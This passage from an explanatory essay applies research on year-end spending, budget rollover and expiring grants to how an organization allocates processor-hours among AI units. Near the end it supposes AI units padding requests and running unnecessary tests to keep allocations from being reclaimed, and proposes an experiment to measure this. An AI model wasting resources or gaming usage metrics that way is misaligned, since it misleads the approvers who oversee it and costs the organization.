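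Comparing similar units can also help bring targets down. Aranda and colleagues studied revenue targets at 376 branches of a travel retailer. When a branch's target was high relative to what similar branches achieved, the company raised it less after a good year and lowered it more after a bad one. Many AI units do nearly identical jobs, so an approver has a similar basis for cutting an allocation. A survey of 666 business entities, described by LSE, found that earnings targets come down after a miss, but mainly for managers who usually perform well.

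### The last week of September

Most US agencies lose money they haven't committed by September 30, the end of the federal fiscal year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) used records of 14.6 million federal contracts, worth $2.6 trillion, from 2004 to 2009. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7 percent of the spending, compared with 1.9 percent if agencies had spread it evenly. One West Coast procurement officer described a call that came every September 30 at 9 p.m., when the fiscal year had just ended in the East. The caller asked whether the officer could use some money in the remaining three hours.

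Their explanation applies even when officials are careful. An agency that can't predict its needs holds money back early in the year, much as an AI unit keeps a buffer. If no emergency comes, the agency gains nothing by returning the money, so it spends the reserve on whatever is available.

Liebman and Mahoney judged quality by government ratings of 686 large information technology projects, with $130 billion in planned spending. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for spending on projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) reports that, in the paper's published version, about 26 percent of last-week projects received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3 percent of the others.

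A few very large projects account for part of this gap. In the 2013 version, when each project counted equally, about 11 percent of last-week projects scored below the middle category, compared with 6 percent of the rest. The difference came from evaluations by the agencies' chief information officers, not from the separate cost and schedule scores. But the sample excluded projects that agencies had already canceled, which probably hides some of the worst ones. Procrastinating officials don't seem to explain the result, because the drop was about as large when the researchers compared projects from the same contracting office.

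Companies have similar deadlines. Décaire and Sosyura found in *On a Spending Spree* that managers with a surplus sharply increased investment just before their budgets reset. These investments brought lower sales and weaker margins, and were more often worth less than they cost. Managers who ran out early stopped spending until the reset. One manager could therefore be buying things of little value while another lacked the money for something useful.

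### Letting savings roll over

The obvious remedy is to let spenders keep what they save. Since 1992 the US Department of Justice has been able to move unused money, up to 4 percent of its annual revenue, into a fund for technology and related projects. Liebman and Mahoney compared the department's spending with that of other agencies.

| Share of spending in the last week | Technology | Everything else |
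|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department had the usual rush in its other spending but not in technology, where it could save. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because only one of its 15 rated projects began in the last week, though that one had the highest rating.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), the published version of the study, estimates the benefit with a simulation. With full rollover, Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13 percent and still get the same value from its spending. Much weaker policies achieve a large part of the gain:

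| Policy | Share of the gain from full rollover |
|---|---|
| Agencies may keep savings for one month | 41% |
| Agencies may keep savings for two months | 66% |
| Agencies may keep savings for four months | 90% |
| Budgets last two years | 64% |

But an approver can easily undo the benefit. If Congress subtracts each dollar saved from the next budget, an agency gains nothing by saving it. Taking back only half the savings still leaves some reason to waste. Suppose an hour next week is worth $1 to a unit, and the unit may keep half of what it saves. Saving an hour is worth 50 cents to the unit, so it does better to use the hour now on a job worth 60 cents, even though that costs the organization $1.

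Rollover therefore works only if the principal sees a surplus and leaves it alone, which outsiders will find hard to distinguish from tolerating a hoard. In 2008 Senator Tom Coburn criticized the Department of Justice for keeping billions of unspent dollars at the end of each year. A limit on the balance, like the department's 4 percent, is a reasonable compromise. For AI units, rollover suits money better than processor-hours, because twenty units with saved hours might all try to use them in the same busy week.

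### Cuts in a crisis

Budgets do come down when the money runs out. The UNCW notes list Charlotte, Miami, New York and Philadelphia among the cities that cut back during or after crises. The American states in Poterba's study also cut back when deficits appeared. AI units' budgets should be easier to cut than those of city services, just as their requests are easier to refuse than a hospital's.

In a crisis, an organization learns that its total allocation is too high, but not which units have the surplus. According to Columbia Business School, finance chiefs often cut every division by the same share, such as 10 percent, because it seems fair. Equal cuts let weak divisions survive while taking money that promising ones could have used well. A unit that expects such a cut also has a reason to build up a surplus first, just as a unit that expects rationing inflates its requests.

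Waiting for a crisis can also be expensive. Suppose the twenty units together hold 400 hours a week that they don't need, at $1 an hour. If a crisis comes once every five years and removes the whole surplus, the organization could spend up to $104,000 on idle hours before each one.

### Grants that expire

An organization can instead give every grant an end date. To keep its hours past that date, a unit has to show that it still needs them, so the approver no longer has to prove that it doesn't. Software engineers use the same idea in leases, which let a program hold a resource for a limited time and free it automatically if the program doesn't renew. Some supercomputing centers also reclaim time partway through the year from research projects that have used little of their allocation.

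A simple version sets the baseline at the highest use in the past 12 weeks instead of the highest ever. For a unit with steady work, the baseline settles at about 116 hours. If average use falls to 80 hours and still varies by ten hours, the baseline falls to about 96 within 12 weeks, while a baseline that never falls would stay above 116. But a steady unit will exceed its 12-week high about one week in 13, so it needs quick access to a shared reserve.

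Reclaiming hours does harm if the unit needs them again before it can get them back. The earlier assumption was that an hour too few does four times as much harm as an hour too many. If the unit must wait a week to recover its hours, reclaiming them is therefore worthwhile only if they would otherwise have been idle for more than four weeks. If the wait is only a day, the threshold falls to four days, so a slow approver should reclaim less than a fast one.

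If an organization deletes a unit's files or shuts down an agent whose knowledge exists only in its context window, returning the storage or processor time won't restore the files or the knowledge. Expiry is therefore safer for spare capacity than for anything that holds the unit's past work.

Fear of losing hours can also lead a unit to use them needlessly. Suppose a unit averages 100 hours a week but wants to keep an allocation of 120 in case of a crash. If the approver looks at the highest weekly use in the past 12 weeks, the unit can keep its allocation by running about 20 hours of unnecessary tests in one week. If the approver looks at average use, the unit has to run 20 unnecessary hours every week, or 240 in all. Getting around the stricter rule takes more hours, so units waste more if they do so anyway.

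The unit may not think of this as cheating. Extra tests usually have some value, and no surplus would appear in the logs. There is evidence that people in agencies and companies behave this way, but nobody seems to have measured how often AI units do. An organization could find out by giving copies of a unit the same work, telling only some of them that unused hours will expire, and comparing how many hours each group uses.

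Lending may be better than reclaiming. A unit could keep its claim to 120 hours and let others use whatever it leaves idle, provided they stop when it needs the hours back. Amazon's cloud business sells spare capacity on such terms, with two minutes' warning before it takes a machine back. Because a unit loses nothing by lending, it has no reason to run unnecessary tests. Lending doesn't reduce the total by itself, and the organization may still be paying for more hours than all its units need. But it gives approvers evidence they usually lack. If a unit has lent out 20 hours a week for six months and never asked for them back, the approver has a good case for a cut. Approvers should make these cuts sparingly, though, because units that lose the hours they lend will stop lending.
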